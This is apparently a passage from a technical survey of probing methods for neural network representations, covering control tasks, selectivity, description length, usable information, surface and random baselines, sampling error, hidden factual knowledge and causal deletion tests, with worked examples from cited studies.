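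A prefix's failure to learn a task on a random model doesn't prove that the prefix can't learn the task by itself. A prefix changes the activations throughout the network, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may stop the prefix from learning.

A 2026 study by Wang and colleagues shows other ways a selectivity score can mislead. They probed checkpoints of two Pythia models for the length and depth of dependency links. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, because a fixed label per word was easier to read than properties that depend on the sentence. It still rose steadily, so a negative score didn't mean the models were learning nothing. In their tasks with pairs and triples of words, no pair or triple occurred in both the training and test data, so the control probe did worse than always guessing the average and scored below zero. Subtracting that negative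 score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

Control tasks can still catch false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), non-linear probes seemed to decode an object's colour from six language models. On one model, the real probe ranked the right colour in its top ten answers 82.4 per cent of the time, but the control probe reached 88.2 per cent. The control probe also matched or beat the real one on the other five models. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by always ranking the common ones highly.

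### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has a set of representations with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the right label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is almost zero when the probe confidently predicts the right label.

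Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block they treat all labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is the online code length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), for i = 1 to S − 1.

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and S is the number of blocks. pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block.

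Suppose there are four possible tags and 16 words, in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. The probe learns the real tags quickly and the control labels slowly:

| Words | Real task: probability of each right label | Bits | Control task: probability of each right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 9–16 | 0.93 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 8 |
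| Total | | 8.8 | | 24 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 × 2 = 32 bits to encode. The probe compresses the real labels by a factor of 3.6 and the control labels by a factor of 1.3. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 16 words, but the control labels would still have a longer code because they took longer to learn.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They gave code lengths in thousands of bits:

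| ELMo representation | Accuracy: real / control | Online code: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the control labels need a code 1.7 times as long. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these vectors, and accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. They call accuracy "wrong" in those eight cases, which I think goes too far. A word's control label never changes but its real tag sometimes does, so a probe that sees only the word has a higher maximum accuracy on the control task. Accuracy correctly measures how many labels the trained probe gets right, and code length adds information about how hard they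 were to learn.

Code length also ranks ELMo's first two layers more consistently than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed, the two layers swapped places in accuracy, but the first always had the shorter code for real tags. Selectivity, by contrast, ranks the second layer higher.

They also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends a description of the probe itself along with the labels. This method removes units the probe doesn't need, leaving between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer of the probes for real tags and between 137 and 481 in those for control labels. The two codes mostly agreed. One exception was coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). On ELMo's second layer, the variational code was longer for the trained network than for a random one (56.8 against 54.3), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

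Researchers still use these codes. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports online code length because accuracy can't distinguish a variable that is easy to extract from one that takes a lot of data to extract. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines code length with a control task, where a selective probe should not compress the control labels at all. This criterion works only if every example has its own random label, which makes the test very easy to pass. With one label per word type, Voita and Titov's probes compressed the control labels by factors of 7 to 17.

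*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the length of the online code depends on the learning algorithm as well as the representation. It also depends on how well calibrated the probe is. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes a probe on a vision-language model that chose the right answer out of four 66 per cent of the time. Its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its loss (1.307) was higher than the entropy of the labels (1.267). By that measure it had extracted no information, although its accuracy was 41 points above chance.

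### Usable information and conditional probing

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of what a limited observer can extract. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve when it sees R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing R. The usable information is

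I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted.

Suppose again that a property holds exactly when one of two numbers is high and the other low, with all four combinations equally common. The information usable by a linear probe is 0 bits. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it as a single number, the usable information rises to 1 bit, though the mutual information was 1 bit all along. Alain and Bengio's probes detected this kind of increase when their error fell from layer to layer. The definition of usable information doesn't specify which family of probes to use,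 and a different choice can rank the layers differently.

Selectivity also doesn't measure how much of the information was already easy to get from the word alone. Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on a baseline B, such as the word vectors, from the score of a probe on R, but this can miss information that R contains and B lacks. For example, if R encoded only the tags that the word doesn't determine, such as whether "walk" is a noun in a particular sentence, it would score below the baseline because most words aren't ambiguous.

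To avoid this, Hewitt and colleagues use conditional probing. They give one probe both B and R, then subtract the score of another probe that gets B and a row of zeros. R gets credit only for what it adds to B, and isn't penalized for leaving out what B already provides. In practice, Pimentel and colleagues' information gain uses separate probes for the two inputs, so it can be negative for the same reason the simple subtraction can.

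Hewitt and colleagues compared conditional probing with simple subtraction on ELMo's two layers. With simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the first layer's lead came from information already available in the word vectors. This supports part of Hewitt and Liang's explanation, but the first layer still had more usable information than the second. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that wasn't in the input layer stayed readable much deeper into the network than simple subtraction suggested.

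A baseline can also reveal a problem that random labels can't. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studies probes meant to detect whether a model saw certain test questions in training. If the questions it saw are older than the others, a probe can separate them by topic or style. Random labels don't track topic or style, so the control score is low and selectivity is high even if the probe detects only those differences. Braun therefore requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that uses only such surface differences, as well as a random-label control.

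Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit to the comparison. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input could. Garg calls the difference headroom, and reports

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several imaginary studies. The right weight for each study depends on its sampling error, which the models see, and on how much the true effects vary, which they have to infer from the results. When Garg moved to data where sampling error dominated, the headroom, or the amount the full input could add, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain from conditional probing also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31. The representation supplied about 95 per cent of the headroom in both cases, so the smaller gain did not mean that the representation had become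 worse.

The data-processing inequality guarantees that no probe can exceed the true ceiling. Garg could compute that ceiling exactly because the data were artificial. For ordinary text, researchers must estimate it by training predictors on the full input. If the estimate is too low, the share of the ceiling that a probe reaches looks too high.

None of these measures shows whether the network itself uses the information, but they answer different questions about what a probe can extract:

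| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Whether a probe does better on real labels than on arbitrary ones | Whether the difference comes from the probe's capacity, from how easily it can identify words, or from a surface cue |
| Mutual information | The most that an unlimited observer could learn from the representation | Whether training made anything easier to extract |
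| Information gain | How much the context adds to the word alone, given very good probes | Reliable values when labelled data are limited; the estimate can be negative |
| Online code length | Whether a probe needs few or many examples to learn the labels | A value independent of the probe, its training method and how well it judges its own certainty |
| Usable information | How much a stated family of probes can extract | Which family to choose, or how much was already easy to get from the input |
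| Conditional probing | What a representation adds to a stated baseline | Whether a small gain reflects a poor representation or an input with little more to give |
| Share of headroom | How much of the information beyond the baseline the probe recovers | A reliable share when the ceiling is badly estimated or close to the floor |

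## Which baselines test a probe on a present-day language model?

Random labels are a common check on a probe, but they measure memorisation only if the labelled items reappear in the test set. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word type has one random label, so a probe that memorises the label of "dog" can reuse it in new sentences. Much recent work instead probes whole questions, texts or images, each of which usually occurs only once, and shuffles the correct labels among them. Researchers often call this a control task too, although it tests something other than memorisation.

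### Random labels for words and for whole items

Suppose every item has its own random label, and label k has probability q_k. A probe predicts label k for a share p_k of the held-out items. Nothing it memorised in training tells it anything about the label of a new item, so its expected accuracy is

Σ p_k × q_k.

With K equally common labels, this is 1/K for every probe, whether it memorises perfectly or not at all. Subtracting it from accuracy on the real task therefore gives accuracy above chance, which is not selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

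*Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, confuses shuffled labels with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. It shuffles the correct labels, cites Hewitt and Liang, and treats the resulting low accuracy (4.7 to 25.7 per cent, depending on the task) as support for its probes. If each image occurs only once, a probe of any size would have scored about as low.

A study of retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question, has the same problem. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained linear probes on 16 language models to predict whether the documents answer the question, fail to answer it, or contradict each other. The probes were right in 69 to 91 per cent of cases. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 0.332 ± 0.013, which is almost exactly the result expected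 from a program that ignores its input. Guessing among three equally common labels gives 0.333 on average, with a standard deviation of √(⅓ × ⅔ / 1,435) = 0.012 on 1,435 test items.

Shuffling the labels can reveal faults in the procedure, such as scoring a probe on its own training examples. It can't show whether the probe relies on a shortcut in the text, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels.

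Huq and colleagues' surface baselines are more informative. A classifier using only word counts got 35.6 per cent right. A smaller language model trained to judge whether one text contradicts or follows from another got 36.9 per cent without further training. However, their data contains a shortcut that neither figure rules out. They made each contradictory case by taking the document with the answer and adding a copy with a different answer, so only these cases contain two nearly identical documents by design. A program that measured how similar the two closest documents are would probably find most of these cases, but a weighted sum of word counts can't, because the repeated words differ from case to case. Huq and colleagues also report 84 to 92 per cent accuracy on RAGTruth, a separate collection of retrieved texts, without training on it. This is some evidence that their results don't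 depend on the shortcut, but its strength depends on how common each label is in RAGTruth.

### Baselines that cannot fail

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) probed seven video-language models for whether the part of a video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The labels come from timestamps in the data. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

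One of the baselines Ben-Ami and colleagues use is a probe on layer 0, the vectors the network receives as input. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, this vector is the same whether or not the evidence has arrived, so the AUROC is exactly 0.500. They report the result because it confirms that the code works, but they warn that a control which cannot fail should never count as evidence by itself.

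Layer 0 is a real baseline at the video positions, where the vectors already contain image features. Layer-0 probes at these positions scored 0.579 to 0.683 across the seven models. Probes on later layers scored 0.733 to 0.905 on the same examples, each above its own model's baseline.

A probe with shuffled labels can also score above chance. On one of the datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.578. The videos in that dataset came from four sources, and the share of positive examples ranged from 57 to 90 per cent across sources. Ben-Ami and colleagues shuffled labels only within groups, which preserved these differences, so a probe that could recognise the source could still do better than guessing. The real probe's AUROC of 0.827 on that dataset should therefore be compared with 0.578 rather than 0.5.

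### Labels that follow a nuisance

The source of a video is a nuisance feature, meaning that it correlates with the label but isn't the property under study. A random-label control becomes a proper test again when its labels depend on a nuisance feature that recurs in the test set.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has two controls of this kind. The researchers had two language models reason step by step and recorded the representation at each token of the reasoning. They then ran the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced one representation in that run with a recorded one. They labelled the recorded representation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. They tested whether a linear probe could predict this label on questions outside its training data.

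Representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe might therefore work out how far along it is and predict the success rate for that point. The first control gives every position one random label, so that positions take the place of word types. The second keeps the real labels but shuffles them among representations at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, and nothing else about the labels survives. Averaged over 25 tasks, the AUROCs were:

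| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes can thus decode position to some extent, but position helps little in predicting the real labels. Selectivity against the second control averages 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and it is positive for all 50 probes. It is barely positive for Qwen's probe on questions about causes, which has a selectivity of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.524.

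These controls have two weaknesses. The researchers tuned the strength of the weight penalty for the real labels and reused it for the controls, which may have made the control probes perform worse. The second control shuffles labels between questions. If some questions are so easy that almost any replacement leads to the right answer, a probe could score well by recognising easy questions, and this would count as selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question's reasoning would test for that.

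### How much do the words alone give away?

A surface baseline is a classifier that gets the raw input and none of the model's activations. For text, researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that appear in many of the texts.

In Bollepally, Yamauchi and West's *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the choice of baseline changes the size of the effect nearly sixfold. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions, and probed every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These are their results on 800 held-out descriptions:

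| Method | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the word vectors entering the network | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe on layer 11 scores 53 points above the shuffled control but only 9 points above a classifier that uses only word counts. Most of the probe's performance can be matched without a language model, since people who are grateful tend to write "thankful" and people who are lonely tend to write "alone".

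The shuffled control is also a poor measure of how much this probe could memorise. The probe was trained on 3,200 texts and had 3,072 weights and an offset for each emotion. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary in d dimensions can produce nearly every possible labelling of a set of points if there are considerably fewer than 2d points and they have no special alignment. Without a penalty on its weights, the probe could therefore have memorised almost any random labels for its training texts and still have scored about 10 per cent on new ones.

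The 9 points are an average over easy and hard distinctions. Bollepally and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of emotions. The probe distinguished "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.5 per cent for TF-IDF. On "afraid" and "terrified", the probe scored 60.3 per cent and TF-IDF 61.4 per cent, so for that pair there is no sign that the model's layers add information beyond what TF-IDF gets from the words.

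The embedding-layer baseline, a probe on the word vectors entering the network, tests whether the model's prior knowledge of word similarities explains the gap between layer 11 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF has to learn from 3,200 texts that "scared" and "frightened" are similar. The model's word vectors can already reflect such similarities, because the model learned them from far more text. If this knowledge explained the gap, the embedding-layer probe should have beaten TF-IDF, but the two are level. The gain at layer 11 therefore comes from processing the words together. A better surface baseline, such as one that counts pairs of words and can tell "not happy" from "happy", might still close part of the gap.

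### Changing the items instead of the classifier

No surface baseline covers every cue a probe might use. Researchers can also choose the items so that the cues no longer correlate with the label.

This matters a lot for the probes that Braun studies, which try to detect whether a model saw certain test questions in training. An earlier probe of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.698 on Wikipedia texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, but these two groups of texts also differ in topic. When the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset, its AUROC was only 0.540 for items the model had seen once and 0.519 for items the model had seen twice.

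Braun's design therefore requires that someone reading only an item's text be unable to tell whether the model saw it in training. Only a random split before training guarantees this. Commissioning new questions matched to the old ones on features such as difficulty and number of steps comes close, as does using a part of the training corpus that its makers held back.

The design also has the probe read only representations from before the answer appears, because later ones may reflect how well the model did. A model does better on questions it has seen, so the probe would then pick up the same inflated test score it was supposed to explain.

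Finally, Braun looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer rather than at its level. A leftover difference in wording may also become easier or harder for the probe to detect in deeper layers. Braun estimates this effect from a placebo comparison, matched for how easily the groups can be told apart by their surface text, and subtracts it.

The correction worked in simulations but not on real models. In six tests on Pythia models, it was largest where the two groups of texts differed most, as intended, but it was noisy. When Braun repeated it with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution used to judge significance. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included this noise. The tests found no trace of seen items, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on them. This leaves open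 whether such a trace exists, and it shows that subtracting an estimated nuisance can reduce precision too much to detect a small effect.

Ben-Ami and colleagues avoid the subtraction with a crossed design. They pick two questions about one video whose evidence appears at different times, then cut two clips, each with the evidence for only one question. Pairing both questions with both clips gives four examples. Each question and each clip appears in one positive and one negative example, so no feature of the question alone or the clip alone, such as the clip's brightness, motion or elapsed time, can predict the label. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.727 on 1,208 such sets, so it must use the relation between the question and the clip. However, it may respond to something simpler than sufficient evidence, such as whether a thing the question mentions is in view.

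The guarantee holds only if examples with the same clip are kept together in either the training set or the test set. In one experiment they weren't, and a probe on the raw image features got an AUROC of 0.069. It had apparently learned each clip's label in training and predicted the same label in the test, where the clip had the opposite one. Reversing its predictions would give an AUROC of 0.931, so a score far below 0.5 is as much a warning as one far above it.

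### Untrained networks, random features and random directions

All of these controls use the trained model. An untrained-model baseline replaces it with one whose weights are random, to test whether the architecture by itself makes the property readable. In the tagging experiments, probes on such a network came close to probes on a trained one. The result depends on whether the researchers also randomise the word vectors. If they do, the comparison covers everything the model learned, and otherwise it covers only the layers above the word vectors.

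The random-weights baseline is also useful for testing sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from transformers with random weights were about as interpretable as those from trained ones, according to an automated scoring method. One plausible reason is that text itself has recurring words and topics, which a random network passes on. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it.

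A random-projection baseline goes after a narrower explanation, that a representation helps simply because it is a long list of numbers. The researcher takes surface features z, such as word counts, multiplies them by a random matrix P to get a vector as long as the model's, and trains the probe on that. Without a further step, this is another control that can hardly fail. A linear probe with weights w computes

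w · (Pz) = (Pᵀw) · z,

which is just a weighted sum of the original word counts. Apart from the effects of a penalty on the weights, it can't do better than a linear surface baseline. Applying a non-linear function to Pz removes this limit, because the probe can then use combinations of words. If a probe on the model's activations beats such random features at equal length, the length of the vector isn't the explanation.

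Comparing a direction in representation space with random directions tests whether it is special. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, where one prompt in each pair mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences between the paired representations. They then scored prompts by projecting their representations onto this direction. In all six models, the scores from at least one layer separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

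They also had another model rate how clearly each response mentioned being tested, and correlated this rating with the score. The highest correlation was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B, but a random direction, also taken at its best layer, reached 0.134. In four of the six models, the random direction had a higher correlation than the real one. With 1,000 prompts, unrelated quantities would give correlations of around 0.03. Random directions can exceed this because many features of a prompt, such as its topic, affect both its representation and the response, so almost any direction shows some correlation.

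The average AUROC over random directions would have been useless here, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.7 has an opposite with 0.3, and the average is 0.5 however different the two groups are. A useful test is how often random directions have an AUROC as far from 0.5 as the real direction's. Even a direction that passes this test may reflect style, since the conversations and the test questions come from different collections. Only a surface baseline or better-matched prompts would address that.

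Random directions also help to judge whether two probes point the same way. Ben-Ami and colleagues compared their probe with a trigger that another team had trained to decide when a video model should respond. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.016. Cosines between random directions in 3,584 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√3,584 = 0.017, so the two are no more aligned than random directions typically are. They could still detect the same property, because a probe's weights also cancel out noise and so can differ from the pattern of activations it responds to. In the chain-of-thought study, the median cosine between the weights and that pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen.

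### Sampling error and the search over layers

A gap between a probe and its baseline may also be due to chance. An accuracy a measured on n independent items has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 1.7 points for the emotion probe and 1.8 for TF-IDF. If the two errors were independent, the 9-point gap would have a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 14 points. The true interval is probably narrower, because both classifiers were tested on the same texts and tend to misclassify the same ones.

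However, items are often not independent. If n items come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of r, they are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent items. A typical task in the chain-of-thought study has 250 questions with about 185 representations each, or about 46,000 in total. With a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to only about 2,400 independent representations. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole videos. Huq and colleagues resample single items, although each question supplies three, so their intervals may be too narrow.

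Choosing the best of many layers can also inflate a probe's score. If all 29 levels of the emotion model were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. That is 3.4 points, more than a third of the gap to TF-IDF. The real figure would be smaller because neighbouring layers make similar mistakes. Bollepally and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training texts. They chose layer 11, which scored 65.6 per cent in cross-validation and 63.6 per cent on the held-out texts.

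Item-level random labels are still useful for measuring how high the best layer can score by luck. Researchers can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the entire procedure each time, including the choice of layer.

| Rival explanation | Control that tests it | When the control is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised labels | One random label per word, position or other recurring unit | The units don't recur in the test set |
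| Test labels leaked into training | Shuffled labels for single items | As a measure of memorising, always |
| The label follows a nuisance, such as position or source | Real labels shuffled within each value of the nuisance | Another nuisance is at work |
| The words or pixels give the label away | Surface baseline; probe on the embedding layer | The baseline can't detect the relevant cue, or its input is the same for every item |
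| The groups differ in topic, style or date | Random assignment or a crossed design | Matched items end up on both sides of the split |
| The architecture alone makes the property readable | Untrained-model baseline | The question is only whether the information is readable, not whether training made it so |
| The representation is simply long | Non-linear random features of equal length | The projection is purely linear |
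| Any direction would do | The spread of scores over many random directions | Only the average is reported |
| The gap is sampling error | Interval from resampling whole questions or videos | There are very few groups |
| The best of many layers was lucky | Layer chosen on separate data, or the whole search repeated on shuffled labels | The shuffled runs keep the layer fixed |

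## If a probe beats the model's own answers, does the model have the skill?

A probe sometimes predicts the right answer to questions that the model gets wrong. But the probe has usually had training that the model hasn't, and it may read information that the model never uses. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model has more knowledge than its answers show, though researchers often draw that conclusion.

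### What 1,600 labelled examples can teach a probe

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compare probes with models' own answers on a task about tools. Before a language model picks a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system, it has to work out what the request requires. Choo and colleagues label each request by whether it needs information from outside the model, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. A question about which element has the symbol Fe gets "no" on all three, while a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest gets "yes" on all three.

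They trained one linear probe per label on 1,600 requests, using the representation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then asked the same model for the three labels, giving it the definitions and four labelled examples. These are the shares of 920 new requests with all three labels right, in per cent, next to the best of three classifiers that see only the text:

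| Model | Probes | Text-only classifier | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 85.98 | 68.04 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 59.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78 | 85.98 | 69.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 54.35 |

Choo and colleagues conclude that the models hold information that they don't reliably express. Alternatively, the probes may have learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the models had to learn it from a description and four examples.

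Some of the scheme's conventions are hard to guess. A question about Cristiano Ronaldo's current club counts as needing outside information, although a model may well remember an answer. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user means to book one. Four examples can't illustrate all eight combinations of labels, whereas the probes were trained on 200 examples of each.

Llama's gap also varies by label. It is 18.5 points for outside information, 8.5 for calculation and 1.2 for changes in the world, where the prompt states a simple rule about verbs. This fits the second reading, though the last label may just be easier.

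The text-only classifier also supports the second reading. It was trained on the same 1,600 labels, without the models' activations, and still beat all four models' own answers. For Llama, it accounts for 18 points of the 26-point gap between the probes and the model's own answers.

The probes do detect information that the text-only classifiers miss. On 220 requests with misleading wording, Llama's probes got all three labels right 60.5 per cent of the time, against 38.6 per cent for the best of those classifiers. One such request gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number, so the title wrongly suggests a need for live data. However, Choo and colleagues don't report how often the model's own answers were right on these requests, so there may be no gap between the probes and the answers.

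The fairest test would give the model the same labels as the probe by fine-tuning it on the 1,600 requests. Training the probe on only four examples would also match the labels, but it would be unfair to the probe because countless flat boundaries can separate four points in thousands of dimensions. If the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed near 68 per cent, that would be strong evidence that the model has information it can't express. If it rose to 94 per cent, the original gap would mostly reflect a lack of instruction.

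Even then, the number of examples matters. If a model reached 94 per cent after 30 examples, when a text-only classifier needs over 1,000 to reach 86 per cent, the model would probably have drawn most of the distinctions before it saw them.

### Hidden factual knowledge

A probe can't learn an unfamiliar fact from examples about other facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use this to make a stronger case. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring possible answers. For a given question, it is

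K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, while an internal score uses the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They drew 1,000 answers from the model for each question. The right answer didn't come up for 64 per cent of questions, so they added it. A second language model graded the answers.

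Two of the three external scores are the probability that the model writes the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third is the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

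| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. But it gives none of the six a probability above one half, so it would reject them all if used as a yes-or-no classifier. K measures ranking, which is a weaker ability than recognising that an answer is right.

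The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The "True" probability was always the best external score, and it is the reason Llama's gap is so small. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues could try only a few, so a better way of asking the model might narrow the gap further.

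For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also produced no other correct wording and gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent. The probe's success is closer to recognition than to recall, as when a person can't think of a name but can pick it out of a list.

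The practical gain was modest. The models' default answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent, and adding the right answer to those samples raised it to 32.0 per cent. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from letting the probe choose among its own answers, rising from 22.7 to 23.7 per cent.

The comparison is still uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores used no labels. The probe couldn't learn from those labels who makes the Volvo B58, but it could learn what right answers tend to look like. All the right answers in its training data matched the spelling in a database, and the right answers added to the test came from the same database. A text-only classifier trained on the same question-answer pairs would show how much such cues help.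 Fine-tuning the model to say "True" or "False" on those pairs would remove the probe's advantage in labels.

Sometimes a different prompt is enough to show that a model has a skill. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None solved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or any other event without a cause. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80 to 87 per cent of trials.

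So the models could produce this material, which few people would have doubted. Shigemura attributes its absence to learned policies that suppress it, but the evidence for that is weak. Human authors, too, may rarely resolve a missed deadline by miracle, and Shigemura didn't measure how often they do. Shigemura also classified the texts alone and counted doubtful cases as having a cause.

### How to test whether a network uses what a probe reads

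To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the representation while the network is running and watch the output. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can delete it by replacing each representation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Every representation then has the same value, zero, along w. They can also keep the direction and change the value. If g is the representation of another input,

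h′ = h + ((g − h) · w)w

gives h the value that g has along w and leaves everything else alone. Suppose w seems to encode whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the network uses w for this, giving a present-tense sentence the value from a past-tense one should make the network continue in the past tense.

A change in the output isn't conclusive, because the new value can act through a pathway that doesn't normally affect the output. An unchanged output is even less informative. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this with a network that stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe that reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number without loss. If the network itself uses only the second number, its output doesn't change, even though it depends on y.

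Training a new probe after the deletion therefore helps to interpret the result:

| Network's output after deletion | New probe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Still succeeds | Nothing about whether the network uses the property |
| Worse | Still succeeds | The network relies on the deleted direction, but the property is still available |
| Worse | Fails | The network needs something in the deleted directions, probably the property |
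| Unchanged | Fails | The network doesn't need the property in a form this kind of probe can read at this layer |

### Refitting in practice

Jiang trained 60 small four-layer networks, four for each combination of three tasks and five designs. In the first task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity). In the second, it tracks the order of three items as they are rearranged. In the third, it reports how many brackets are open. The designs were transformers, LSTMs and three other designs that carry a running state along.

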